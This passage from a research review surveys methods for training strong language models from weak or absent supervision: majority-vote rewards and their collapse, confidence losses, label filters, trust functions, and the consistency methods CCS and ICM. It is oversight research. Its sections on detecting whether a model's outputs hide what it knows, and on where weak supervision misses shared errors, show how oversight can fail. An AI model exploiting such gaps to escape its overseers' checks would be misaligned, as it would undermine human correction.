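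To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed the updates that vote-based rewards and true labels would give on the same responses. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction in five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the vote-based update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. They also deliberately corrupted the true labels. Flipping up to 30% of the rewards at random preserved the update's direction. The direction was lost when they flipped the same share using one rule for all questions, which favoured short wrong responses over long right ones.

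This matches how linear students learn from weak labels, averaging out random errors but reproducing systematic ones. It also makes the result less useful for oversight, because Wilson and colleagues expect majority-vote rewards to fail where errors are shared, as with widely held misconceptions, and those are among the errors an overseer would most want to catch. Even on maths, the model trained with true labels performed better in the end.

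### Collapse

If a model answers "7" to every question, every vote is unanimous and every response earns the full reward. Several studies have found that models trained for a long time on majority votes drift towards giving the same answer to every question.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight responses per problem. With majority-vote rewards, accuracy on separate validation problems rose early and then fell sharply. As it fell, the number of different final answers in each batch shrank, until the model gave one answer to whole batches of unrelated problems. When the researchers extended training to ten passes over the data, agreement was high and accuracy was close to zero. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, avoided the immediate collapse but still got worse late in training.

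They trace the collapse to the final answer's tokens. The reward depends only on the answer, and making one number more likely for every question takes a much smaller change than altering the reasoning. During training, the model's answer tokens moved far from their original distribution, while its reasoning tokens moved much less. The collapse is also hard to reverse, because when all the responses to a question earn the same reward, none is above average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

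Collapse depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority-vote rewards on three pairings of model and subject. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed on science questions after a sharp rise in reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths while its training reward kept rising. Only a maths-specialised model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, stayed stable on maths. Difficulty matters too. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) found that the most common answer was wrong much more often on harder maths tests than on easier ones.

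*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that wrong pseudo-labels cause the damage. It trained three Qwen3 models on maths in three ways: with true labels, with majority votes, and with majority votes after removing every wrong one. With all the majority votes, the models improved briefly and then deteriorated, and the accuracy of their pseudo-labels was already falling before performance dropped. With the wrong votes removed, the models stayed stable, but this is a diagnosis rather than a usable method because removing those votes requires ground truth.

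*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently led to rising reward and falling accuracy. This seems backwards, because more data usually helps prevent this sort of failure.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the pattern as a race. Training makes the model surer of its favourite answer to each problem, and once it is sure, a general bias can't easily change that answer. But each problem receives only a 1/N share of the training when there are N problems. Any parameter that affects all answers at once, such as a general preference for a particular number, collects signal from every problem, so its growth doesn't slow as N rises. With enough problems, the shared preference wins before the individual answers have settled. In a simplified model with two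 possible answers, the critical number of problems is

N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

where δ is the size of the random bias that starts the process, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, and G shrinks as the model's initial confidence grows. When each vote has three samples, a model that gives its favourite answer 70% of the time can train on about five times as many problems as one that does so 60% of the time. Above roughly 79%, a small shared bias dies out whatever the number of problems.

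Ding removed the parameters in a small transformer that could shift all answers together, and collapse disappeared. It returned when Ding restored them. The formula is less reliable for real networks. It ranked training runs by risk but underestimated how often they collapsed.

Ding's account and the finding that wrong votes cancel probably describe different stages of training, which would explain why they may seem to conflict. Wilson and colleagues checked the errors at the start and after 10 and 20 updates, when mistakes on different problems still had little in common. Ye and colleagues' runs lasted about 300 updates, long enough for a small shared preference to grow.

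### Remedies, and where they get their information

The remedies either change how training uses the votes, without adding information about which answers are right, or bring in an outside check.

Ye and colleagues' own remedy belongs to the first group. They still reward a response according to how common its answer is, but they block the update on the answer tokens, so the model can raise its reward only by changing the reasoning that comes before. They also ask the model to compare pairs of its solutions and count the resulting answers as extra votes. Training stayed stable, and average scores came close to those from true labels:

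| Model | Majority vote | Masked answers and extra votes | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The majority-vote column makes that method look better than it is, because where a run collapsed, Ye and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored best on labelled validation problems. Someone without labels wouldn't know when to stop training. Taking more samples didn't give the same benefit as the extra votes. With the mask in place, going from 8 to 64 responses per problem left the smallest model's average at 34.4 and made training take about five times as long.

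Lin and colleagues track how often each problem's most common answer changes between updates. While it keeps changing, they shrink the rewards and give a small reward to common minority answers. If a once-contested answer then stops changing, they skip many of the later updates on that problem. The method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on four maths tests from 42.3% to 45.5% and cut Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0%. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the most common answer only when the majority exceeds a strict threshold, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers.

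Another option is to keep the responses varied. Ding added a bonus for using many different answers across a batch. The bonus stopped the model from settling on a single answer, but the model then collapsed in another way, and accuracy still suffered.

All of these methods can preserve a right answer that is becoming less common, or slow the spread of a wrong one, but none can detect when a stable, popular answer is wrong. They are still label-free, so they don't change the claims about supervision and steering.

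*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compares ways of overturning the most common answer after an initial vote. Sampling eight more responses from the same model rarely changed the result, and never did when at least seven of them had to agree on a different answer. Running programs as an outside check worked better. With a threshold of six out of eight, it corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones.

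Liao and colleagues use the same kind of check during training. A language model turns each response's calculations into a short Python program, and a response whose answer matches the program's output gets extra votes. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% with plain TTRL to 20.8%. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, it rose only from 95.0% to 95.2%. The check helps most where false majorities are common. It can still fail if the program repeats the response's misreading of the problem, because running the program checks only the calculation.

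*JURY-RL* (2026) uses the majority vote only to propose an answer, and rewards that answer if a formal proof check confirms it. When the check is inconclusive, the method ignores the leading answer and spreads a small reward over the others, so that training doesn't reinforce an unproved majority answer.

Neither the interpreter nor the proof checker is a weak supervisor, so success with them doesn't support the supervision claim either. They also work only on tasks that a machine can check, which are the tasks people need the least help overseeing.

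The remaining remedies use some true labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues obtain them for 20% of the training samples, choosing those whose wrong votes would distort training most. In their comparison of selection rules, labelling randomly chosen samples did not prevent collapse. With true labels for 10% of the data, the best method that Yang and colleagues tested reached 47.9% on maths, slightly above the 46.7% reached with true labels for all of it.

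Yang and colleagues also tried a business task, assigning loan applicants to credit-limit bands. They scaled the scores so that training on 500 labelled cases alone scored 100. Adding 1,000 unlabelled cases with majority-vote labels lowered the score to 97. A lender's credit bands are partly its own convention, so a model's most common answer is a poor guide to them. Two methods that used the labelled cases to decide which votes to trust scored 111 and 114.

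## The student's confidence, in the loss and in choosing which weak labels to keep

Majority voting over the student's samples doesn't use the weak supervisor. Most methods in weak-to-strong papers keep the weak labels but use confidence, the probability a model puts on its own answer, to limit how closely the student follows them. Confidence can change the student's training target or determine which weak labels stay in the training set. How much the supervisor contributes depends on settings that papers often report only in an appendix.

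### How the auxiliary confidence loss works

The best-known method of this kind is the auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues designed to let a student disagree with its supervisor. On a yes/no task, each weak label is a probability of "yes", and plain fine-tuning pulls the student's own probability towards it. The auxiliary loss pulls it towards a mixture:

target = (1 − *a*) × weak label + *a* × student's hardened prediction

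Hardening rounds the student's current probability to 1 if it is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The weight *a* is the student's share of the target. Burns and colleagues set it to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

Suppose the weak label is 0.3, a low-confidence "no", and the student puts 0.8 on "yes". The hardened prediction is 1, so with *a* = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student from 0.8 down towards 0.3, but the auxiliary loss nudges it up.

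When *a* exceeds 0.5, the weak label can't move an example's target across 0.5, so it affects how sure the student becomes of its answer but not which answer that is. If the hardened prediction is 1, the target is at least *a*, even if the weak label is 0. If the hardened prediction is 0, the target is at most 1 − *a*, even if the weak label is 1. With *a* = 0.75, the weak label can only move the target between 0.75 and 1 in the first case, and between 0 and 0.25 in the second.

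The loss looks like pure self-training here because the argument covers only one example at one moment. The weak labels have more influence over a whole training run.

Most of that influence probably comes early. The weight *a* starts at zero and rises steadily to its maximum over the first 20% of training. If the maximum is 0.75, *a* passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. In a run with two passes over 10,000 examples, the student has trained on roughly 2,700 weak labels by then. A hundred weak labels can settle a single yes/no choice, so 2,700 should be plenty to select among a few concepts the student already has.

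The student also uses the same parameters for every example. A weak label that can't flip its own target still contributes to the update, which can push the student's prediction on a similar example across the threshold and flip that example's hardened prediction.

Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold to the median prediction in each batch, so half the examples always round to 1. This assumes that half the correct answers are "yes". A prediction of 0.8 rounds to 0 if most of the batch scores higher. The result depends on how the student ranks an example against the others, and weak labels on the others can change that ranking.

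So it matters a great deal which side of the threshold the student is on when *a* gets large. With a weak label of 0.3 and *a* = 0.75, the loss pulls a student above the threshold to 0.825 and a student below it to 0.075, and the student will tend to stay at whichever value it reaches. On this reading, the weak labels help choose the student's starting concept and the loss then reinforces it. If that is right, scrambling the weak labels only after the warm-up should barely change the student, which would be a good test.

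### Where the loss helps and where it fails

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the auxiliary loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On many datasets, the student almost matched its ceiling. In a few settings, it agreed with the ground truth more often than with the weak labels it had trained on. The loss also made the choice of stopping point matter less. When the gap between the models was large, choosing that point by ground truth instead of by agreement with the weak labels added about 0.15 to PGR under plain fine-tuning but only about 0.05 with the auxiliary loss.

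The loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. It also helped little, or did harm, when the student and supervisor were close in size and on datasets where larger models do worse even with true labels. These results are to be expected, because the method reinforces the student's own answers and so should help when those answers are much better than the labels.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* provides an independent test with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and two supervisors, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA). The table gives accuracy in percent.

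| Task and supervisor | Supervisor | Plain fine-tuning | Auxiliary confidence loss | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 93.4 |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 89.9 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
| CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 89.7 |

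On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student scored below its supervisor (PGR −0.11). Plain fine-tuning had barely worked there either. The student probably hadn't learned the right concept by the time its own predictions dominated the loss, which then reinforced its mistakes.

The table also contains decent evidence that the auxiliary loss did not bypass the supervisor in these experiments. On each task, the student, the questions and the loss stay the same and only the supervisor changes. The better supervisor raised the student's accuracy by 7 points on SciQ, 8 on CosmosQA and 20 on BoolQ. If the loss had made the weak labels irrelevant, the student would have scored about the same with either supervisor.

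EleutherAI's replication, with Llama 3 8B as the student, found a much weaker effect. The loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 informative datasets. If the two methods were equally likely to win on each dataset, the loss would win at least 16 times only about 1.3% of the time. But the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another), probably because the declines on the other five datasets tended to be larger than the gains. The result doesn't contradict Burns and colleagues, because EleutherAI estimate that their pair of models falls in the size range where the loss had little effect in the original experiments too.

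EleutherAI also tried two related losses, one that penalised uncertainty directly and one that trained only on examples the student was still unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than plain fine-tuning. EleutherAI suggests that plain weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything a student of this size knows about these tasks.

EleutherAI expected repeated self-relabelling to cause drift towards whatever is most salient. The auxiliary loss has the same risk because it relabels the data at every step, although the remaining share of the weak label should slow any drift.

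In the product confidence loss, a variant from Burns and colleagues, a confident weak label can still outweigh the student's prediction. The loss multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the products to sum to one. With a weak label of 0.3 and a student prediction of 0.8, the target is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. If the weak label is 0.1, a more confident "no", the target drops to 0.31, which favors the supervisor's answer. In preliminary experiments, this loss beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks but did much worse than the main version. In the six Qwen comparisons, however, it was always within two percentage points of the main version, a small difference for anyone who wants the supervisor to keep some control over individual answers.

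### Filtering by the supervisor's confidence

A filter drops the weak labels that seem unreliable and leaves the rest unchanged. It can use the supervisor's confidence or the student's, and papers don't always make clear which. The difference matters because when a filter uses the supervisor's confidence, both the labels and the choice of which to keep come from the supervisor, and nothing comes from the student.

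Burns and colleagues tried the simplest filter, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. The supervisor was generally more accurate when it was more confident, so the remaining labels had fewer errors. But filtering helped only when the weak labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and was no longer useful by 70% to 80%. They saw this on both language tasks and chess.

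This is probably because a weak model is most confident about easy questions. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues trained students on equal numbers of examples with true labels and varied only the difficulty. Students that also saw hard examples generally did better than those that saw only easy ones. In chess, students trained on easy puzzles did no better on hard ones than a model with no puzzle training. A confidence filter therefore removes wrong labels but also narrows the set of questions, so it is worth using only when many labels are wrong. How much the narrowing hurts depends on how one measures difficulty. When GPT-4 ranked the questions instead, training on the easy ones generalized very well to the hard ones.

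*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) asks the weak supervisor each question several times and drops the questions on which its answers vary. It reports that this filtering consistently beat plain fine-tuning across several datasets and pairs of models. The disagreement with Burns and colleagues could come from the different measure of confidence, less accurate supervisors, or a filter that discards less of the data.

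Another approach filters out the difficult questions and later brings them back. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the student first trains on the weak supervisor's labels for questions that the supervisor answers consistently. It then labels the discarded questions itself, and a second filter removes its inconsistent answers. This deals with the bias towards easy questions, but it means that the student, rather than the supervisor, labels the hard questions, where oversight matters most.

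The supervisor's confidence can also adjust the loss without removing any weak labels. One loss that Xu and colleagues describe blends two forms of cross-entropy according to how far the weak label is from 0.5.

### Keeping the labels on which both models agree

A filter that uses the student typically keeps an example only if the weak label matches the student's answer. Such filters are easy to invent, and automated research agents have invented some too.

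Agreement filtering keeps only the examples where the weak label matches the student's answer. Replacing the weak labels with the student's answers would leave the training set unchanged. So the student trains on its own labels, and the supervisor only influences which questions are in the set.

The student's influence over which weak labels are kept can still be valuable. Suppose that on a yes/no task the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student 85%, and that their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of the questions, and both are wrong on 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%. A filter that keeps only the questions where they agree therefore keeps 64% of them, and 59.5/64, or 93%, of the kept labels are right, compared with 85% of the student's own answers.

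Now suppose the supervisor also gets every question wrong that the student gets wrong. Both are right on 70% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. The filter keeps these 85% of the questions, but only 70/85, or 82%, of the kept labels are right. The student alone is right on 85% of all questions. The filter does worse because it discards exactly the questions that the student got right and the supervisor got wrong.

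| Share of the student's errors that the supervisor also makes | Questions kept | Kept labels that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% (independent errors) | 64% | 93% |
| 50% | 70% | 89% |
| 79% | 79% | 85% |
| 100% | 85% | 82% |

The filtered labels are more accurate than the student's own if the supervisor agrees with the student's mistakes at a lower rate than with its correct answers. They are equally accurate if the two rates are the same, and less accurate if the supervisor agrees with the mistakes at a higher rate.

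Real pairs of models lie somewhere in between, and there is some reason to doubt that their errors are independent. *CritICL* (2026) compared how often small and large models of the same family fail in various ways. The combined failure profile of the small Qwen models had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that of the large one, and for Llama the correlation was 0.88. These correlations don't measure whether the models fail on the same questions, so they can't be applied directly to the table, but they do suggest that its top row is optimistic. Training on the weak labels adds to the problem because the student copies some of the supervisor's errors, and a filter that uses this student's answers will let those errors through.

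EleutherAI tested a related filter. They trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal features, using the weak labels, and dropped the 10% of examples where a classifier's prediction most strongly contradicted the label. Students trained on the remaining examples did worse than students trained with plain fine-tuning.

Agreement is more informative when there are many possible answers, because two models that are both wrong will seldom agree. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) applies this to maths problems. It keeps a problem if the weak model and the strong model, prompted with examples, reach the same final answer. One copy of the strong model then trains on the weak model's written solutions and another on the strong model's own. Both copies then answer the problems, and the filter runs again on their answers. After the first round, the filter compares only answers from copies of the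 strong model, so the weak supervisor affects it only indirectly.

An agreement filter is a poor tool for steering the student, even if it improves accuracy. If the supervisor prefers poems that mention the sun, the student can learn this preference only from pairs on which it disagrees with the supervisor, and the filter removes all of them.

### Classifiers that decide which labels to trust

One can train a separate component to predict which labels are right, instead of comparing the two models' answers. The component needs its own training labels, which in the most successful examples are ground truth, usually from another dataset.

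*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses the student's own knowledge to decide when to consult the supervisor. Its method has four steps:

1. The strong model answers questions from ARC, a set of school science questions, and the researchers check the answers against ARC's ground truth.
2. A classifier on top of the strong model learns from those results to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.
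3. On the target task, a question with a P(IK) above 0.8 gets the strong model's own answer as its label. Other questions keep their weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.
4. The student trains on this mixture and continues to train the classifier at the same time.

The component that decides whom to trust therefore learns from ARC's correct answers. It uses no ground truth from the target task. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the method reached 83.3% on SciQ, 68.6% on BoolQ and 75.1% on CosmosQA, ahead of the auxiliary loss on all three. With the better supervisor, the researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed to PGR:

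| Version | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Label adjustment only, no classifier | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Classifier trained but not used to choose labels | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The surprising result is in the third row, where the student trains on weak labels throughout and the classifier isn't used to select labels. This version still achieves about three quarters of the full method's improvement on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Training on ARC's ground truth as a side task seems to improve the student by itself. The contributions overlap, since adjusting the labels without any ground truth does almost as well on SciQ and BoolQ. Still, it would be wrong to credit the whole gain to knowing when to ignore the supervisor.

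It is also unclear whether the classifier measures what the student knows. The researchers print six example questions from SciQ, each with a proposed answer for the model to judge. The proposed answer is right in the three with a P(IK) of 99.6% and wrong in the three with a P(IK) of about 13% (one is "acid snow" for what forms when certain gases dissolve in rain). Six examples are very weak evidence, but a classifier trained on ground truth could partly be learning to recognise correct answers.

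How well the classifier transfers depends on the task. The researchers scored it by AUC, the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher P(IK) than one it gets wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. After training on ARC, the classifier scored 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 0.48 on school maths problems, the task least like its training data. That failure is worrying for a method meant for questions nobody can check.

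Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead use the supervisor's internal state to select weak labels. Their trust function is a small neural network that takes this state at the end of an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. They train it on a source dataset with ground truth, apply it to the weak labels on a target dataset, and keep the labels with the highest scores. The student trains only on the supervisor's labels, but their selection depends on ground truth from the source dataset.

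The main experiment used MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, as the source and five other multiple-choice datasets as the targets. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for the largest student in each of two model families.

| | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak supervisor | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student without any training | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7 | 86.0 |
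| Weak labels with the most confident supervisor | 75.1 | 85.7 |
| Weak labels on which two supervisors agree | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| Weak labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| True labels | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Selecting by the supervisor's confidence made almost no difference. Selecting by agreement between two supervisors helped the OLMo student and hurt the Qwen one. The trust function did about as well as true labels for both students.

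In the second row, a student with no training already has a PGR of about 0.8, because it is far better than its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student rather than from the supervisor. On that scale, the untrained student scores zero, and the OLMo student recovers 12% of the possible improvement from random weak labels and 96% with the trust function.

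However, the trust function may have had more help than its description suggests. Its AUC was 0.996 or higher on three of the five targets (OpenBookQA and the easy and challenging parts of ARC) and between 0.69 and 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA. More surprisingly, trust functions trained on MMLU did better on average across the five datasets (0.92) than those trained on the datasets themselves (0.82). Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute this to MMLU's size, about 100,000 labelled examples compared with between 1,000 and 10,000 for the other datasets.

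Overlap between the datasets could explain it better. TensorFlow's *hendrycks test*, a catalogue entry for MMLU, lists an "auxiliary" training set of 99,842 questions, which matches the 100,000. Those questions come from older datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA according to GitCode's *cais mmlu*, a copy of the dataset's description. The auxiliary folder in Hugging Face's *mmmlu* also has separate files for both parts of ARC and for OpenBookQA. If Uzunoğlu and colleagues used this set, the trust function had probably already trained on the correct answers to many of the questions whose weak labels it later filtered. This is an inference from the size and contents of the files, but it would explain why those three targets have the near-perfect scores. The filter would have been close to using ground truth from the target tasks, so a result close to true labels would be no surprise. This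 wouldn't mean that the students had seen their test questions.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also use target ground truth openly, to set the number of labels to keep. This number is the count of correct weak labels on the target questions, capped at 2,000. Every filter keeps the same number, so the ranking is fair. A real supervisor wouldn't know this number, so the researchers suggest choosing the cut-off with a small labelled sample from the target task.

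A maths experiment gives better evidence that the idea works. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, then used it to choose 500 weak labels from the harder MATH dataset. The supervisor was Gemma 3 1B and the student was Llama 3.1 8B. They picked Llama because Qwen models can improve at maths even when the rewards are meaningless. The untrained student scored 45.8%. Training it on unfiltered weak labels lowered this to 43.0%, and training it on the supervisor's most confident labels lowered it to 41.3%. With the labels chosen using the trust function, the student reached 51.1%, compared with 51.7% with true labels.

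On chess, the largest Qwen student did better with the trust function (44.1%) than with true labels for randomly chosen puzzles (39.9%). Nearly all the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the trust function's puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the true ones, the student scored 43.6%.

The filter needs ground truth from a labelled source dataset, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues name as a limitation. None of the baselines trains the student directly on that data, so the experiments don't show whether the weak labels add anything to it. The trust function also works only within one type of task. When it was trained on chess and tested on multiple-choice questions, its AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing.

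Ground truth can also reach a filter through the supervisors. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge individual steps of reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. Several automatic labellers gave each step weak labels, and the filter kept a step if the labellers agreed on it and tended to agree on the 20 most similar steps. Training on about 62% of the step labels nearly matched training on all of them. But every labeller used the true final answer, either by seeing it while judging a step or by checking how often continuing from the step led to it. Their agreement therefore partly reflects that answer.

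The filter also misses errors that the labellers share. In the film-review example, where three whole groups of paraphrases had the wrong label, Chan and colleagues' two tests would find agreement on every review and all its neighbours, so the filter would keep every review.

Li and Cai assume that some ground truth is needed and ask how much. They use a small set of clean "anchor" labels to choose among several weak supervisors and decide how much weight to give each. The best supervisor for a given student may not be the most accurate, because the student picks up some errors and not others. In their theory, the number of anchors needed to choose well depends on how many supervisors are compared, not on the size of the student's representation. If this holds outside the theory, a few supervisors could be compared with few anchors even for a very large student, provided that somebody can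 supply correct labels for the task.

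## Consistency methods that drop the supervisor altogether

Consistency methods start from the questions alone, whereas confidence losses and filters start from weak labels and adjust how closely the student follows them. Consistency methods rely on true answers being consistent with each other. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true, and neither can two different answers to the same sum. If a model already represents which answers are true, a search for consistent judgements might find them without a teacher. Such a search might also keep working on tasks too hard for people to label, and the post *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits* argues along these lines that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones.

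### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, and leaves the model unchanged.

1. Turn each yes/no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
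2. Run the model on both statements and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No".
4. Train the probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ (for "Yes") and p⁻ (for "No").

Without the third step, the probe could learn to tell "Yes" from "No", the most obvious difference within each pair. The method assumes that truth is the next most obvious difference, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that it may not be.

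The probe has no labels to learn from, so its loss uses only the relation between the two probabilities:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Training minimises the sum of the two terms, averaged over all pairs. Four possible outputs for one pair show why CCS needs both and what they leave undetermined.

| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
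| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The confidence term penalises a probe that gives both statements a probability near 0.5, and the consistency term penalises one that labels both statements false. The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the loss can't distinguish a probe that labels every true statement true from one that labels every true statement false. CCS finds a direction in the activations, but the loss doesn't specify which end of it means "true".

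That choice is a single bit of information, and it has to come from outside the loss. For their evaluation, Burns, Ye and colleagues took whichever orientation gave the higher test accuracy. A weak supervisor could supply the bit instead, much as 100 labels from a 60%-accurate supervisor could settle which of two piles of film reviews was positive. A real probe needs more labels because it also makes mistakes. If the probe is 71% accurate and its errors are independent of the supervisor's, the same supervisor agrees with the correctly oriented probe on only 54% of questions, so 100 labels give the right orientation about 80% of the time. Raising that to 97%, the rate for perfectly sorted piles, takes about 500 labels.

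In principle, logic can instead determine which end of the probe means "true". Suppose the probe puts two statements at opposite ends. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and whichever end the probe assigns it to is the false end. This works because "and", unlike negation, does not treat true and false symmetrically. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed the trick without testing it, and Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used such conjunctions in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method depends on the model's activations also reflecting the truth of compound statements.

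In the original results, CCS averaged 71.2% across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for zero-shot prompting (with the answers balanced between the two options) and 83.7% for a probe trained on ground truth. CCS recovered only about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the trained probe.

A second experiment tested whether CCS could find knowledge that a model's answers didn't show. The researchers put absurd questions and answers before each prompt, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The zero-shot accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because most of the other models hardly reacted to the absurd text, and correct answers in the same position had a similar effect. The text may have confused UnifiedQA without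 making it "lie".

Truth was also easy to find on these datasets. Using the direction in which the paired activations differed most gave 70.1% accuracy without any consistency loss, and CCS sometimes did well after training on a single pair. Both results suggest that truth was a very salient feature of these tasks, which makes them favourable tests for any label-free method.

### Internal coherence maximization

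Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for a set of labels instead of a direction. It labels every example, scores the full set of labels, and changes labels to improve the score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the final labels.

The score has two parts. **Mutual predictability** measures how well the model can guess each label after seeing all the others. For a labelled dataset D, with examples xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it is

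P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

The other examples are in the model's prompt, so the search involves no training. P(D) is high when the labels follow one concept the model recognises. It can also be high when every label is the same, because a long run of "True" makes another "True" easy to predict.

**Logical consistency** is meant to rule that out. People write a simple rule for the task, such as "two different answers to one question can't both be true", and I(D) counts the pairs of labels that break it. The full score is

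U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of the first part. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it if the search is rejecting too many labels.

They illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

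There are 16 ways to label these four statements true or false. Statements 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do 3 and 4, which leaves four consistent labelings. The table compares three of them with the labeling in which all four statements are true. The probabilities are invented, and the scores use natural logarithms.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | α × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
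| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −241 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

The sensible labeling scores highest among the consistent ones. The second row flips every label in it, and CCS could not choose between the two. ICM can choose because its labels are the words "True" and "False", the statements contain the word "harmless", and the model learned in pretraining how people use these words.

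With these numbers, though, the nonsensical last row has the best score of all. (I(D) is 4 there because the formula counts each contradictory pair once in each order.) With α at 50, a few contradictions cost very little. Wen and colleagues ran into the same problem, since maximising U(D) alone left many contradictions in the labels. Their search therefore repairs contradictions directly:

1. Give eight examples random labels and repair any contradictions.
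2. Pick another example, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to examples with labels.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every permitted combination of labels for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If it falls, keep the change anyway with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
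6. Go back to step 2.

The search can revisit old labels, so early mistakes can be corrected. In one test, Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, and accuracy dropped only moderately. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a labeling that no single change can improve.

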